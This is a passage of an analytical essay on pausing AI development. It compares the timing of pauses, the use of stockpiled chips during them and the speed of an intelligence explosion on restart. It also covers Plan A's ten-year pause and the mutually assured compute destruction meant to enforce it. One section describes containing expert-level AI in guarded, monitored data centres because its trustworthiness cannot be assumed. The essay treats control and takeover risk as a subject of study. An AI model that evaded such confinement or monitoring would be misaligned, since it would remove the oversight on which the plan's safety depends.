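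A later pause could still be better if safety research became more productive with stronger models, or if lessons from weak models stopped applying to stronger ones. Gan tests both possibilities with a twelve-month pause that moves capability-research compute to safety. In the basic case, the pause works best when it starts at month 0, cutting the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. Month 0 remains best even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. If half of the safety knowledge loses its value along the way, the best start moves to month 2.1, but the gain from waiting is only 0.03 points.

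Delaying the pause lowers the risk noticeably only when both changes happen together. The best start is then month 9.2, which leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for a pause at month 0. This advantage is small for a plan that requires a government to act on time nine months into a takeoff.

A cap on monthly risk could force a pause to start later still. In the case where both changes happen, Gan considers a cap of 0.15 on the monthly hazard. If the twelve-month pause started before month 13.5, the research done during it would not protect the final models well enough to keep them below the cap. If it started after month 15.8, the laboratory would already have exceeded the cap. The best start between those dates lowers the risk by 43.2 points, compared with 47.9 for the best date without the cap.

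### Using spare chips for safety instead of catch-up

Gan proposes a policy called learn-then-replay, which uses the fact that a delayed laboratory can follow its old path with a smaller share of its compute for research. For the first twelve months, the laboratory spends all its compute on safety research while capability stays at the Automated Coder. It then develops at its original pace with 12.5 percent of its compute, and the other 87.5 percent can go to safety. Every milestone arrives exactly twelve months late, with no catch-up.

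If safety research is as productive as Gan's calibration implies, this leaves a 2 percent probability of catastrophe. If the laboratory instead returns safety research to its usual 5 percent share after the first year and gives the rest of the spare compute to customers, the probability is 9 percent. Under the safer version, customers receive nothing until month 30 and lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have had over five years.

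Gan also looks for a version that loses customers less value but still keeps monthly hazard below about 0.05. The laboratory spends the first 7.5 months on safety research alone. It then gives 21 percent of compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers until the takeoff period ends. Customers lose 4.1 percent of five-year value, and the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent.

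Replay gives up the benefit of moving quickly through dangerous levels. If safety research achieves nothing, a twelve-month pause followed by replay raises the probability of catastrophe by about 0.7 points, while one followed by catch-up lowers it by 4.7. But if hazard rises with the square of speed, replay still adds only 0.7 points and catch-up adds 2.7. These figures are new calculations from Gan's model. A regulator unsure how speed affects risk would therefore lose fairly little by choosing replay, and would gain a lot if safety research worked.

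Enforcement is the main difficulty. A company with four times its earlier compute would have a strong commercial reason to put more of it into capability research. Some safety research also advances capability. When Gan assumes that a fifth of safety compute does so, a safety pause followed by ordinary catch-up lowers the risk by 48.7 points instead of 54.8.

### What the same delay buys under different rules

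Besides the rule that allows only older models in AI research, the AI Futures Project offers three options for slowing American laboratories. One is a complete pause, which it regards as a stopgap until the government can enforce rules that let training resume. Another sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research. Companies would have to publish the safety work, so any capability research hidden in it would also help their competitors.

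The group thinks the best system in principle would be a cap on risk. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's risk for the coming period, and the government would limit it to, say, 1 percent a month. The group warns that companies would press the assessors for lower estimates, and that a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked.

To compare these options, Gan adjusts each one so that no milestone arrives more than about twelve months late. The table shows the change in the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points, from a baseline of 75 percent.

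| Rule | Safety research as productive as in the calibration | A quarter as productive | Useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | −58.6 | −15.3 | +5.4 |
| Pause with freed compute used for safety | −54.8 | −20.8 | −4.9 |
| Pause with all compute used for customers | −12.3 | −6.4 | −3.6 |
| Cap on monthly risk | −10.5 | +24.5 | – |
| Only older models for AI research | −6.8 | +12.1 | +16.8 |

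The cap does poorly because it slows the laboratory mainly near the end, when operating the current model is most dangerous. A lower monthly hazard can still add up to more danger if it lasts long enough. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, cares most about slowing down late, when haste is riskier and smarter AI systems can help with safety research and governance.

Both positions can be consistent, because the ranking depends on how the productivity of safety research changes as models improve. If it triples over the takeoff, Gan's cap lowers the risk by 65.0 points, more than any other rule in the table, and the pause that uses freed compute for safety lowers it by 55.3. The disagreement over early and late slowing is therefore largely about whether stronger models make safety research much more productive, which researchers could begin to measure now.

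### When to begin

The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive slowing should begin at roughly the Automated Coder milestone, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. In August 2026, some members thought starting aggressive slowing immediately was clearly good in expectation and others thought it was neutral or weakly good, but all favoured trying a moderate version at once.

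The group compared capability paths for minimum compute shares introduced at different dates. An earlier start delays the Automated Coder but lengthens the takeoff period by less. Whether that is worthwhile depends on when the danger is greatest. In Gan's scenario the danger comes mostly near the end, which counts against placing most of the delay before takeoff begins. The comparison assumes the rules stay in force indefinitely, so it does not measure catch-up after they end. The group does warn that under an international agreement, unused compute could cause a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolves.

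Starting early also has political advantages. A government that plans to wait for the Automated Coder may change its mind, or may recognise the milestone only after laboratories have passed more dangerous ones. Starting earlier would also set a precedent and give officials practice. However, an early slowdown could reduce the American lead over China, unless it also gave companies time to protect their models from theft.

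Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects an early pause to have the opposite political effect. People might conclude that it was pointless and be less willing to pause later, when it would do more good. He also lists a build-up of compute or algorithms among the ways a pause could backfire.

### Bostrom's case for a brief, late pause

Bostrom would move quickly until a laboratory has AGI (AI with roughly human-level general ability, a definition he deliberately leaves imprecise) and then pause before full deployment. The slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Until AGI exists, safety researchers have to work with weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Once it exists, they can test the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research.

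Bostrom therefore expects a burst of very rapid safety progress lasting weeks to months, followed by about a year of fairly fast progress. Progress then slows as researchers solve the easier problems. Under many assumptions about risk, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. In some cases, speeding up development beforehand is worthwhile because researchers reach the productive stage sooner.

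These calculations count only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 if it arrives safely, so people who die during a delay miss the chance of a much longer life. In the simplest version, launching superintelligence immediately gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching it, unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds 97 percent. Anyone who also counts future generations has a stronger reason to wait, because extinction would prevent them from ever living.

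Gan and Bostrom also count different harms from waiting. In Bostrom's main calculations, people go on dying of ordinary causes during the pause, but the finished system adds no danger until launch. Bostrom notes that AI just short of AGI could make the world more dangerous, which would favour a shorter pause. In Gan's scenario, a model at the top of the scale carries a state hazard of 0.60 a month even after the safety research done along the way, so operating it for one month would mean a 45 percent chance of catastrophe. A pause at that point makes sense only if the laboratory can contain the system while studying it, so that most of the danger comes from deployment and little from the system's existence.

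## Automated researchers on stockpiled chips

In Gan's calibration, a twelve-month pause doubles the pace of progress on restart no matter when the pause begins, because extra chips help research equally at every stage. But chips may help much more once AI can do AI research, because a laboratory can then use them to run AI researchers as well as to train models. If development halted just after that point and chips kept accumulating, the research workforce could grow several times over on the day of the restart.

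*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. At that rate, the stock would grow tenfold in 23 months.

### How chips become researchers

An AI researcher is a program, so a laboratory can run as many copies as its chips allow. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express the number as

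copies = software efficiency × compute used to run them / compute needed per copy

Software efficiency is how much AI work a given amount of compute can do. If it stays constant during the pause while a laboratory's compute grows tenfold, a laboratory that stopped with 10,000 automated researchers restarts with 100,000, without having to recruit or train the new ones.

The laboratory could also give each copy more computing power so that it works faster, up to a point. Faster copies help more than extra ones when each step depends on the result of the last. Or it could run more experiments. Much AI research consists of training small models to test ideas, and ten times the chips can train ten times as many models of the same size at once.

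OpenAI already uses most of its research chips for experiments and seems to be moving more of them to automated research labor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that final training runs used 10 percent of the company's R&D compute in 2024 and experiments used the rest. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, though the paper found no published figure for the share itself.

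After an early pause, AI running on the stockpiled chips cannot do most of the researchers' work. Laboratories grew their staff two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, but they cannot add tens of thousands of experienced people on the day of a restart. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as a set of interdependent tasks, some of which only people can do. Those tasks limit how fast the others progress, however many chips the laboratory owns.

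New calculations from this model show how large the difference could be. Suppose a laboratory's AI systems supply ten times as much research labor as its human staff, but only on the tasks AI can do. Ten times the chips would then raise total research capacity by 5 percent if AI can do a quarter of the tasks, and about sixfold if it can do nine tenths of them. These figures count only research labor, so they leave out the larger training runs and additional experiments that would still benefit human researchers after an early pause.

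### Why progress may speed up or fade

More researchers produce better software, which lets the same chips run more researchers. Whether this loop accelerates progress depends on the returns to software research, usually written r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research, research labor is the only limit, and the number of chips is fixed. Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But each doubling also gives the laboratory twice as many researchers to do that research. The time needed for each doubling therefore changes by a factor of

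2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1, every doubling takes equally long. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion, because AI systems keep improving their successors' software without needing more chips. If r is below 1, the extra researchers cannot keep up with the growing difficulty, and progress slows.

Small differences in r compound. If the first doubling takes six months and r is 0.8, the fifth takes a year and the tenth more than two years. If r is 1.2, the fifth takes less than four months and the tenth about two months.

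### A restart with ten times the chips

The example below assumes that r is 1.2 and that, just before the halt, software is improving fast enough to double its efficiency in six months. The milestone is software 32 times as efficient, which takes five doublings. In the first case, labor limits research, so better software speeds it up by adding AI researchers. In the second, experiments limit research, so only more chips speed it up, because the added researchers have no spare chips to test their ideas.

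| | Research labor is the limit | Experiments are the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Months to the milestone with the original number of chips | 23 | 176 |
| Months to the milestone with ten times the chips | 2.3 | 18 |
| Resumption speed | 10 | 10 |
| Pace at the milestone, relative to just before the halt | 18 | 0.6 |
| Delay after a 23-month pause, in months | 13 | 4 |
| Share erased | 43% | 83% |

In the first four rows, the number of chips stays fixed once research begins. In the last two, it grows by a factor of 3.3 a year throughout, with or without the pause. All the figures are new calculations.

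Progress restarts ten times as fast in both cases. When labor is the limit, it keeps accelerating, and the laboratory goes through five doublings in about ten weeks. When experiments are the limit, progress slows as ideas get harder to find. It returns to its pre-halt pace after about nine months, though by then software is 16 times as efficient.

The pause ends up delaying the milestone more when labor is the limit, because the milestone was only a year away to begin with. When experiments are the limit, it was more than two years away, so developers have longer to use the stockpiled chips and recover most of the lost time.

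Both columns assume that ten times the resources produce ten times the research. The actual gain is smaller because researchers duplicate one another's work. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, according to *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Forethought's essay on the group's proposal for an international slowdown. Gan's assumption of diminishing returns gives a factor of 3.2.

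The experiments may also have to grow with the models they are meant to improve. If a useful experiment must be nearly as large as the latest training run, a laboratory that uses its stockpile for a run ten times larger can do no more experiments than before. The larger run produces a stronger model, but research on better algorithms resumes at the old pace. To do ten times as many experiments, the laboratory would have to keep its training runs at their old size.

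Better software might instead reduce the compute that experiments need. Models of a fixed capability take less compute as software improves, so if researchers could keep learning from such models, the number of experiments would grow along with the number of researchers. Progress could then accelerate even if it were limited by experiments.

### Estimates of the returns

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) assumes that AI can do all AI research, which matches a late pause. Tadepalli compares its estimate of r with his own and with those of Eth and Davidson (2025), Erdil and colleagues (2024), and Ho and Whitfill (2025).

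| Estimate | Technology | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1 to 4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

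Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges run from below 1 to above it. Davidson and Houlden's range alone allows progress either to slow sharply or to accelerate. If the first doubling took six months, the fifth would take 32 years at the bottom of their range and about 25 days at the top.

Tadepalli's estimate divides the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research inputs. He measures efficiency mainly by how fast the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions has fallen. Other researchers inferred that rate from the prices of openly available models. Combining it with three estimates based on training gives efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year. He measures research inputs by the number of staff at leading laboratories, which grew about 2.4-fold a year.

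Counting only staff leaves out the compute used for experiments. If research inputs had instead grown as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, the same efficiency figure would give an r of 0.77, and progress would fade. So the estimate of r depends on whether labor or experiments drive progress.

In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over every research task, so an explosion also requires the share of tasks that only people can do to shrink fast enough. He estimates how fast it shrinks from METR's time horizons and the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. On his central estimates, this condition is met by a wider margin than the one on efficiency.

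He then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges of six inputs. Both conditions held in 49 percent of them, though he stresses that this isn't the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

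In this model, a stockpile of chips adds to the supply of AI research labor and makes progress faster from the first day. It changes neither condition, so it doesn't affect whether progress keeps accelerating.

### Whether labor can replace experiments

Whitfill and Wu looked for evidence in how AI companies spend their money. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. How much companies increased compute per employee in response indicates how easily one can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If the elasticity is above 1, abundant AI labor can largely make up for scarce compute, but if it is below 1, compute eventually limits research.

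Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with 27 yearly observations. A simple comparison of compute and labor gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that one can easily replace the other. A second version counts the experiments a company can run at close to the size of the latest models, and it gives −0.10. In theory the elasticity cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that compute and labor cannot replace each other at all.

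The two results lead to opposite forecasts. If the first is right, an explosion requires only that r exceed 1. If the second is right, ideas must become so much easier to find as software improves that a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

Neither result is secure, because the companies did not publish their research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate cited above, in which experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute that year, suggests a very different ratio. Using the wrong ratio would do little harm if the true one was constant, but a changing ratio could badly distort the second result, because the method in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed.

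The first result is also less stable than it looks, because the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently. They describe the outcome as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, although it is not statistically distinguishable from it.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also finds the evidence on compute mixed. It concludes from limited data that a software explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow, but that nobody knows whether they do. That may depend on how well researchers can predict the results of large experiments from small ones. If AI systems became steadily better than people at making these predictions, a fixed stock of chips would support more and more useful experiments.

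Even if compute eventually limits software progress, that progress may speed up a great deal first. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a standard economic formula in which labor and compute are modest complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83. Under this formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers using today's chips would make software progress about 30 times as fast. If doubling both inputs doubles research output, ten times the chips would raise that ceiling to about 300 times today's pace. The article quotes Epoch AI's view that nobody has a good estimate of how strongly the two inputs depend on each other.

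### How strong the feedback is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* avoids having to specify how labor and compute combine. It asks how much each improvement in AI raises the productivity of AI research, and multiplies three quantities to measure the strength of the feedback:

feedback = returns to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to software

Progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs if the product of three quantities exceeds 1: the returns to research, the response of capability to software, and the gain in research productivity from added capability. The paper sets the returns to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. The response of capability to software is about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The feedback therefore sustains itself if each extra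 point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

The actual gain appears to be about 9 percent per point of Claude's score. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, and the paper divides this gain across the 16 points Claude's score had risen since February 2025. It considers the fourfold figure very likely too high, which would make the true feedback weaker. But the 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the paper expects that each further point is adding more than the last. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* judges that the gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

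*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers a second way to estimate the response of research to capability, using the share of R&D spending that goes on running AI researchers. Under its formula, the 15 percent threshold would require a share of at least half, or essentially all on the less favorable estimate. These figures are rough because the underlying study of how capability trades off against extra computing dates from 2023. They suggest that a pause beginning in late 2026 would probably come before the feedback could sustain itself, unless OpenAI's 100-fold increase started from a much larger share than seems likely.

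### Starting an explosion or speeding one up

Stockpiled chips do different kinds of harm depending on what limits progress. If research labor is the limit and r exceeds 1, an explosion was already likely without the pause, and the stockpile makes it faster. In the example, the laboratory makes as much progress in 10 weeks as it would have made in 23 months on its original chips, which leaves researchers and governments little time to respond at each new level of capability.

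If experiments are the bottleneck, progress on the original chips would have been slow, and people would have had years to adapt even after automating research. With the stockpiled chips, the fifteen years of software progress in the example take a year and a half. This burst isn't strictly self-sustaining, because it slows as it continues, but it could carry AI past dangerous levels of capability that the shortage of chips would otherwise have kept far off.

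The stockpile can also raise a limit on training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which training compute limits the gains from better algorithms, so automated researchers could produce many improvements that nobody could use. Capability at that limit rises with the square of training compute, so ten times the chips would raise it a hundredfold.

Another obstacle is that AI may speed up some parts of model development much more than others, especially those where a program can quickly check the result. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves half of its maximum efficiency, for example, even a million AI researchers can only double that efficiency. The paper predicts that such differences will produce spurts of growth that stall when the slower parts become the limit. With ten times the chips, these stalls would still happen,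 but sooner.

According to Forethought, someone who already expects an intelligence explosion, and puts the risk of human extinction from it at 99 percent, has little more to fear from one that runs 100 times as fast. But for someone who expects a shortage of compute to prevent an explosion, and puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent, the stockpile could greatly increase that risk. People who doubt that AI can rapidly improve itself on today's chips therefore have the most reason to object to a late pause that lets chips accumulate.

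## Plan A: pausing near expert level while chips accumulate

Under Plan A, a late pause proposed by the AI Futures Project, governments would hold AI software back for about ten years, starting just before an intelligence explosion, while letting chips accumulate. By 2040 the world would have roughly 10,000 times as much AI computing power as in 2030, so it would matter a great deal whether the agreement held.

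The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presented the plan in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its detailed scenario, the American and Chinese governments cooperate, and superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group has kept revising the text, so figures can differ between versions. Timewell's *ai 2040 forecast explained* (2026) found corrections and updates from as late as 23 September.

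### What the plan restricts in each period

In the scenario, the two governments reach a deal in 2029. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), they take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides can inspect. Each can then see what the other is training. Scott Alexander, who wrote this summary, also wrote parts of the scenario, so he knows it well but is not an independent judge of it.

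Summaries give different start dates for the pause because the plan restricts software and capability at different times. Forethought dates the pause from about 2030, when software progress stops, while Gan dates it from 2035, when capability stops rising. AI systems still become more capable between those dates, mainly because developers train them on more chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, describe the whole period as roughly a decade of slower, transparent development.

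| Period | Software | Chips | Most capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029, after the deal | No progress | Governments trace chips and move them to shared sites | No progress |
| 2030 to about 2034 | Tight limits on new algorithms | Fivefold growth a year until the end of 2033, then slower | Rises under a ceiling that both countries lift together |
| About 2035 to 2040 | Tight limits on new algorithms | Growth of 1.3- to 2-fold a year | Stays near the level of top human experts |
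| From 2040 | AI systems help decide the pace | No stated limit | Rises to superintelligence |

In the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a post of suggestions for further work, the initial complete halt is short. The governments gain enough confidence in their safeguards to resume scaling in January 2030, though they could stay paused for longer. From then on, companies may research new algorithms but must publish them. The Consortium, which oversees the agreement, decides which ones are too dangerous to use.

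During the second halt, researchers use expert-level AI systems to work out how to make stronger ones safe. The systems run inside guarded data centres, where people and other AI systems check what they do. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan relies mainly on this confinement and does not assume that the systems are trustworthy.

The restart comes in 2040, but its timing depends on governments first being very certain that their AI systems are aligned, meaning that the systems reliably pursue the goals people intended. Governments then give those systems the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons. Alexander says that the intelligence explosion follows soon afterwards only because the story has to keep moving, and that if the AI systems wanted until 2100 to be sure of their work, people should give them that time.

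### Why the plan lets chips grow

The group prefers more chips to better software partly because new algorithms spread easily and would reach secret projects, whereas additional compute would not, according to a reply under the AI Futures Project's post. The group expects to trace about 98.5 percent of existing chips. If a country hid the other 1.5 percent and could not add to them, legal chips would outnumber hidden ones by more than 600,000 to one by 2040. Alexander reports that the group estimates a hidden project of this size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

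Extra chips may also lead to safer systems than extra software would. Forethought notes that developers with plenty of compute can use very large models that reason in readable text, instead of smaller models whose reasoning people cannot follow.

But chips that protect against a small secret project become a danger if a party to the deal breaks it. Alexander considers such a breakdown the biggest risk of moving too slowly. He points out that the American and Russian treaties limiting nuclear weapons lasted for decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years.

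### The dry-tinder calculation

Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, compares the accumulated chips to dry tinder. In his analogy, a city stops a fire at its gates and then builds large wooden structures to study it, so if the fire gets in, it spreads much faster than it would have before.

Davidson's calculation starts from the growth rates in the group's supplement. The stock of compute grows by 0.7 factors of ten a year from 2030 to 2033 and by 0.1 to 0.3 factors of ten a year from 2034 to 2040. Three years at 0.7 give 2.1 factors of ten by the start of 2033, or about 126-fold. One more year at 0.7 and six at 0.2, the middle of the slower range, give another 1.9, or about 79-fold. Davidson rounds both to 100-fold, which is fair because their product is 10,000-fold. Using the ends of the slower range instead would give a total of about 2,500-fold or 40,000-fold.

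He then applies the group's estimate of a fivefold speedup for each tenfold rise in compute. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would run 5², or 25, times as fast as it would have in 2030. In 2040 it would run 5⁴, or 625, times as fast, which he rounds to 600. An explosion that would have lasted a year in 2030 would take about 15 days in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

The multiplication is correct, but the answer depends heavily on the ratio of five. The AI Futures Project's post gives a central estimate of six, with an 80 percent confidence interval from 3.5 to 8. Gan's model implies 3.2.

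| Speedup from ten times the compute | Speedup in 2033 | A one-year explosion then takes | Speedup in 2040 | A one-year explosion then takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 (Gan) | 10 | 37 days | 100 | 3.7 days |
| 3.5 (AI Futures Project, low) | 12 | 30 days | 150 | 2.4 days |
| 5 (Forethought) | 25 | 15 days | 625 | 14 hours |
| 6 (AI Futures Project, central) | 36 | 10 days | 1,296 | 7 hours |
| 8 (AI Futures Project, high) | 64 | 6 days | 4,096 | 2 hours |

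All rows except Forethought's are new calculations. The high and low ends of the group's interval differ by a factor of only 2.3, but each is compounded four times, so the results for 2040 differ by a factor of 27.

### Whether the ratio holds over 10,000-fold growth

The group estimated how much a tenfold cut in research compute would slow an explosion. Davidson uses that estimate to predict how much more compute would speed one up, and assumes that each further tenfold increase helps as much as the one before. That assumption becomes doubtful after a few tenfold increases, because steps that must happen in order still take a minimum amount of time.

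Even a few such steps greatly reduce the speedup in 2040. Suppose that seven days of the year-long explosion consist of steps that extra chips cannot shorten, and that the ratio of five applies to the rest. The explosion then takes 21 days in 2033, which is 17 times as fast instead of 25. In 2040 it takes 7.6 days, which is 48 times as fast instead of 625. If the fixed steps took 30 days, the speedup would be 8 in 2033 and 12 in 2040.

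The estimate for 2033 is therefore much more reliable than the one for 2040, and "a single day" is at most an extreme case. The difference may not matter much to governments, because even a week is too short to negotiate a new agreement and hardly long enough to find out what has happened.

A country that broke the deal would also control only some of the world's chips. Forethought reports that under the plan, the United States' share of world compute falls from 80 percent before the deal to 35 percent in 2040, while China's rises from 8 to 20 percent and everyone else's from 12 to 45 percent. American compute would therefore grow about 4,400-fold and Chinese compute 25,000-fold. With a ratio of five and no fixed steps, an explosion using all of a country's chips would run about 350 times as fast in the United States, and 1,200 times as fast in China, as it would have with that country's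 pre-deal chips.

Much smaller projects would also become dangerous, because one percent of the 2040 stock would be 100 times as much compute as the whole world had in 2030. Davidson counts this as a separate problem, since a growing number of companies and countries could start a fast explosion during the 2030s, and each would have to worry about all the others.

### A long delay with a sudden end

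A collapse of the deal would increase the speed of progress far more than it would shorten the delay. Suppose the halt begins just before a year-long explosion would have started. If the deal collapses three years later and the explosion then takes 15 days, developers make up 350 days, which erases 32 percent of the pause. After a ten-year pause, even an instant explosion would erase only 10 percent. By Davidson's ratio, progress on resumption would be 25 times as fast as without a pause after three years, and 625 times as fast after ten.

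People who mainly want more years before superintelligence would therefore get most of them even if the deal failed. But they would lose the year they could have spent watching AI systems grow stronger and correcting faults along the way.

The planned restart involves the same risk. If research resumed at full speed on every chip in 2040, the explosion would be just as fast as after a collapse. To limit this risk, the plan has aligned AI systems decide how quickly to proceed, at a time when no rival can race them. An agreement that reached 2040 without such systems would need another limit on the pace, such as Gan's rule that a delayed laboratory use only a small share of its compute for research.

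### Algorithms that nobody has used

Algorithms that companies had published but were not allowed to use would build up alongside the chips. A country that broke the deal could adopt all of them almost at once. It would begin with more capable systems and more automated researchers, but fewer improvements left to discover.

The size of this stock would depend on how much research continued. One commenter in the AI Futures Project's announcement thread doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, because agencies would take months to notice and act on each new method. Algorithmic efficiency normally rises about threefold a year. If research continued at half that pace for ten years and the Consortium allowed none of the results into use, applying the unused methods afterward would make software about 240 times as efficient.

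The real stock should be smaller, since the Consortium would approve some methods. The group also hopes that companies will spend less on finding algorithms if they have to publish them. Another commenter thought this ignored the advantage of using a discovery first. A third reported that Romeo Dean, who led the plan's compute modelling, had accepted on a podcast that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulation, because publication alone might not deter research enough.

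Unused algorithms would probably help a large defector more than a small secret project. A commenter estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, close to the 88 percent in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction. If that holds for later methods, the published algorithms would most help whoever controlled the biggest data centres.

### Agreeing to destroy the chips

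The plan deals with the accumulated chips through an agreement to destroy them if the deal fails, which the group calls mutually assured compute destruction. In Forethought's description, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and American chips need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. Chinese data centres go to Canada, and their chips need messages from the United States. If either country broke the deal, the other would stop sending messages and destroy the violator's data centres.

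The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this a version of mutual assured AI malfunction, an earlier proposal in which states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any attempt at AI dominance. Unlike in that proposal, both sides in Plan A would agree to the threat beforehand and place their data centres where they would be easy to sabotage.

Each country would also store as many chips as it owned before the deal, out of the other's reach. Destroying the rest would therefore return the world to roughly the compute of 2030. An explosion would again take about a year, apart from the effect of the published algorithms. If governments did this, it would remove nearly all of the speedup Davidson calculates.

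He has three doubts about whether they would. Inspectors would have to detect a violation reliably and very quickly, since an explosion lasting days could be over before they confirmed their suspicions. The other country would then have to act before the violator could protect what it had gained. As chips accumulate, the explosion would become faster, leaving less time for both tasks. Both would also be harder if a third power caught up. European data centres, for example, might be partly within China's reach and partly within America's, so each country would have to trust its rival to do its share.

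Davidson worries most about political will. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation. The same fear would work against Plan A, because China might not destroy American data centres if it knew it would lose its own.

China would also fall further behind by carrying out the threat. In 2040 it would have more than half as much compute as the United States, but only a tenth as much after the destruction. A Chinese government that no longer believed a fast explosion could end in disaster would have good reason to join the race instead.

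The economic cost would be enormous. To stop the violator from quickly making new chips, countries would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them. By then, these factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests that, as chips accumulate, highly reliable AI systems might carry out the destruction without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy.

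Davidson raised the problem while the plan was still a draft, and he remains sympathetic to it overall. The AI Futures Project has not withdrawn its version, but it replied by suggesting that someone write one that limits compute instead of algorithms, which it thinks would also be easier to enforce.

### Less and less time to respond

Accumulating chips can also weaken an agreement while both countries are still keeping it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI systems. Gan asks how long the follower would need to reach the leader's frozen level if it secretly started again.

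The follower's progress comes from two sources:

follower's pace = its own research + 0.106 × capability gap

The second term represents what the follower learns from the leader's work, which closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month. At first this learning accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress, but it contributes less as the gap narrows, so the follower needs twelve months to make up a six-month lead.

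A follower that waits before cheating needs less time to close the gap, because the gap stays the same during the pause while the follower's growing compute doubles the speed of its research every year.

| Months of compliance before the follower cheats | Months it needs to reach the leader's frozen level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

An inspection system that takes ten months to detect a violation would be fast enough at the start of this pause. A year later, the follower would catch up before the system detected the violation, even though neither country had gained on the other during that year.

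Gan then asks how much inspection would be enough to make cheating unattractive. Let C be the value to a country of continued cooperation, B the value of cheating without being caught in time, and R the value of an open race, which follows if the other side finds out in time. If inspectors discover violations at an average rate of m a month, the chance that they miss one for w months is exp(−mw). Cheating does not pay if

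exp(−mw) × B + [1 − exp(−mw)] × R ≤ C

which means that

m ≥ (1/w) ln[(B − R)/(C − R)]

The required inspection rate is inversely proportional to w, the time available to respond, so halving w doubles the inspection needed. But no country will spend more on inspection than it gains from cooperating. In Gan's example, B is 3.2, C is 2.5 and R is 1. Given these values and the cost of inspection, countries can afford enough inspection only while the response time is at least 6.9 months. The response time falls below that after 18.9 months of compliance. Halving the cost of inspection extends this period of compliance to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

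Nobody has measured any of these values, so the dates are only illustrative. The standard for "enough" inspection is also modest, since a country that cheated would still have a 68 percent chance of escaping discovery in time at the minimum rate. That rate deters cheating only because the race that follows discovery is so much worse than cooperation.

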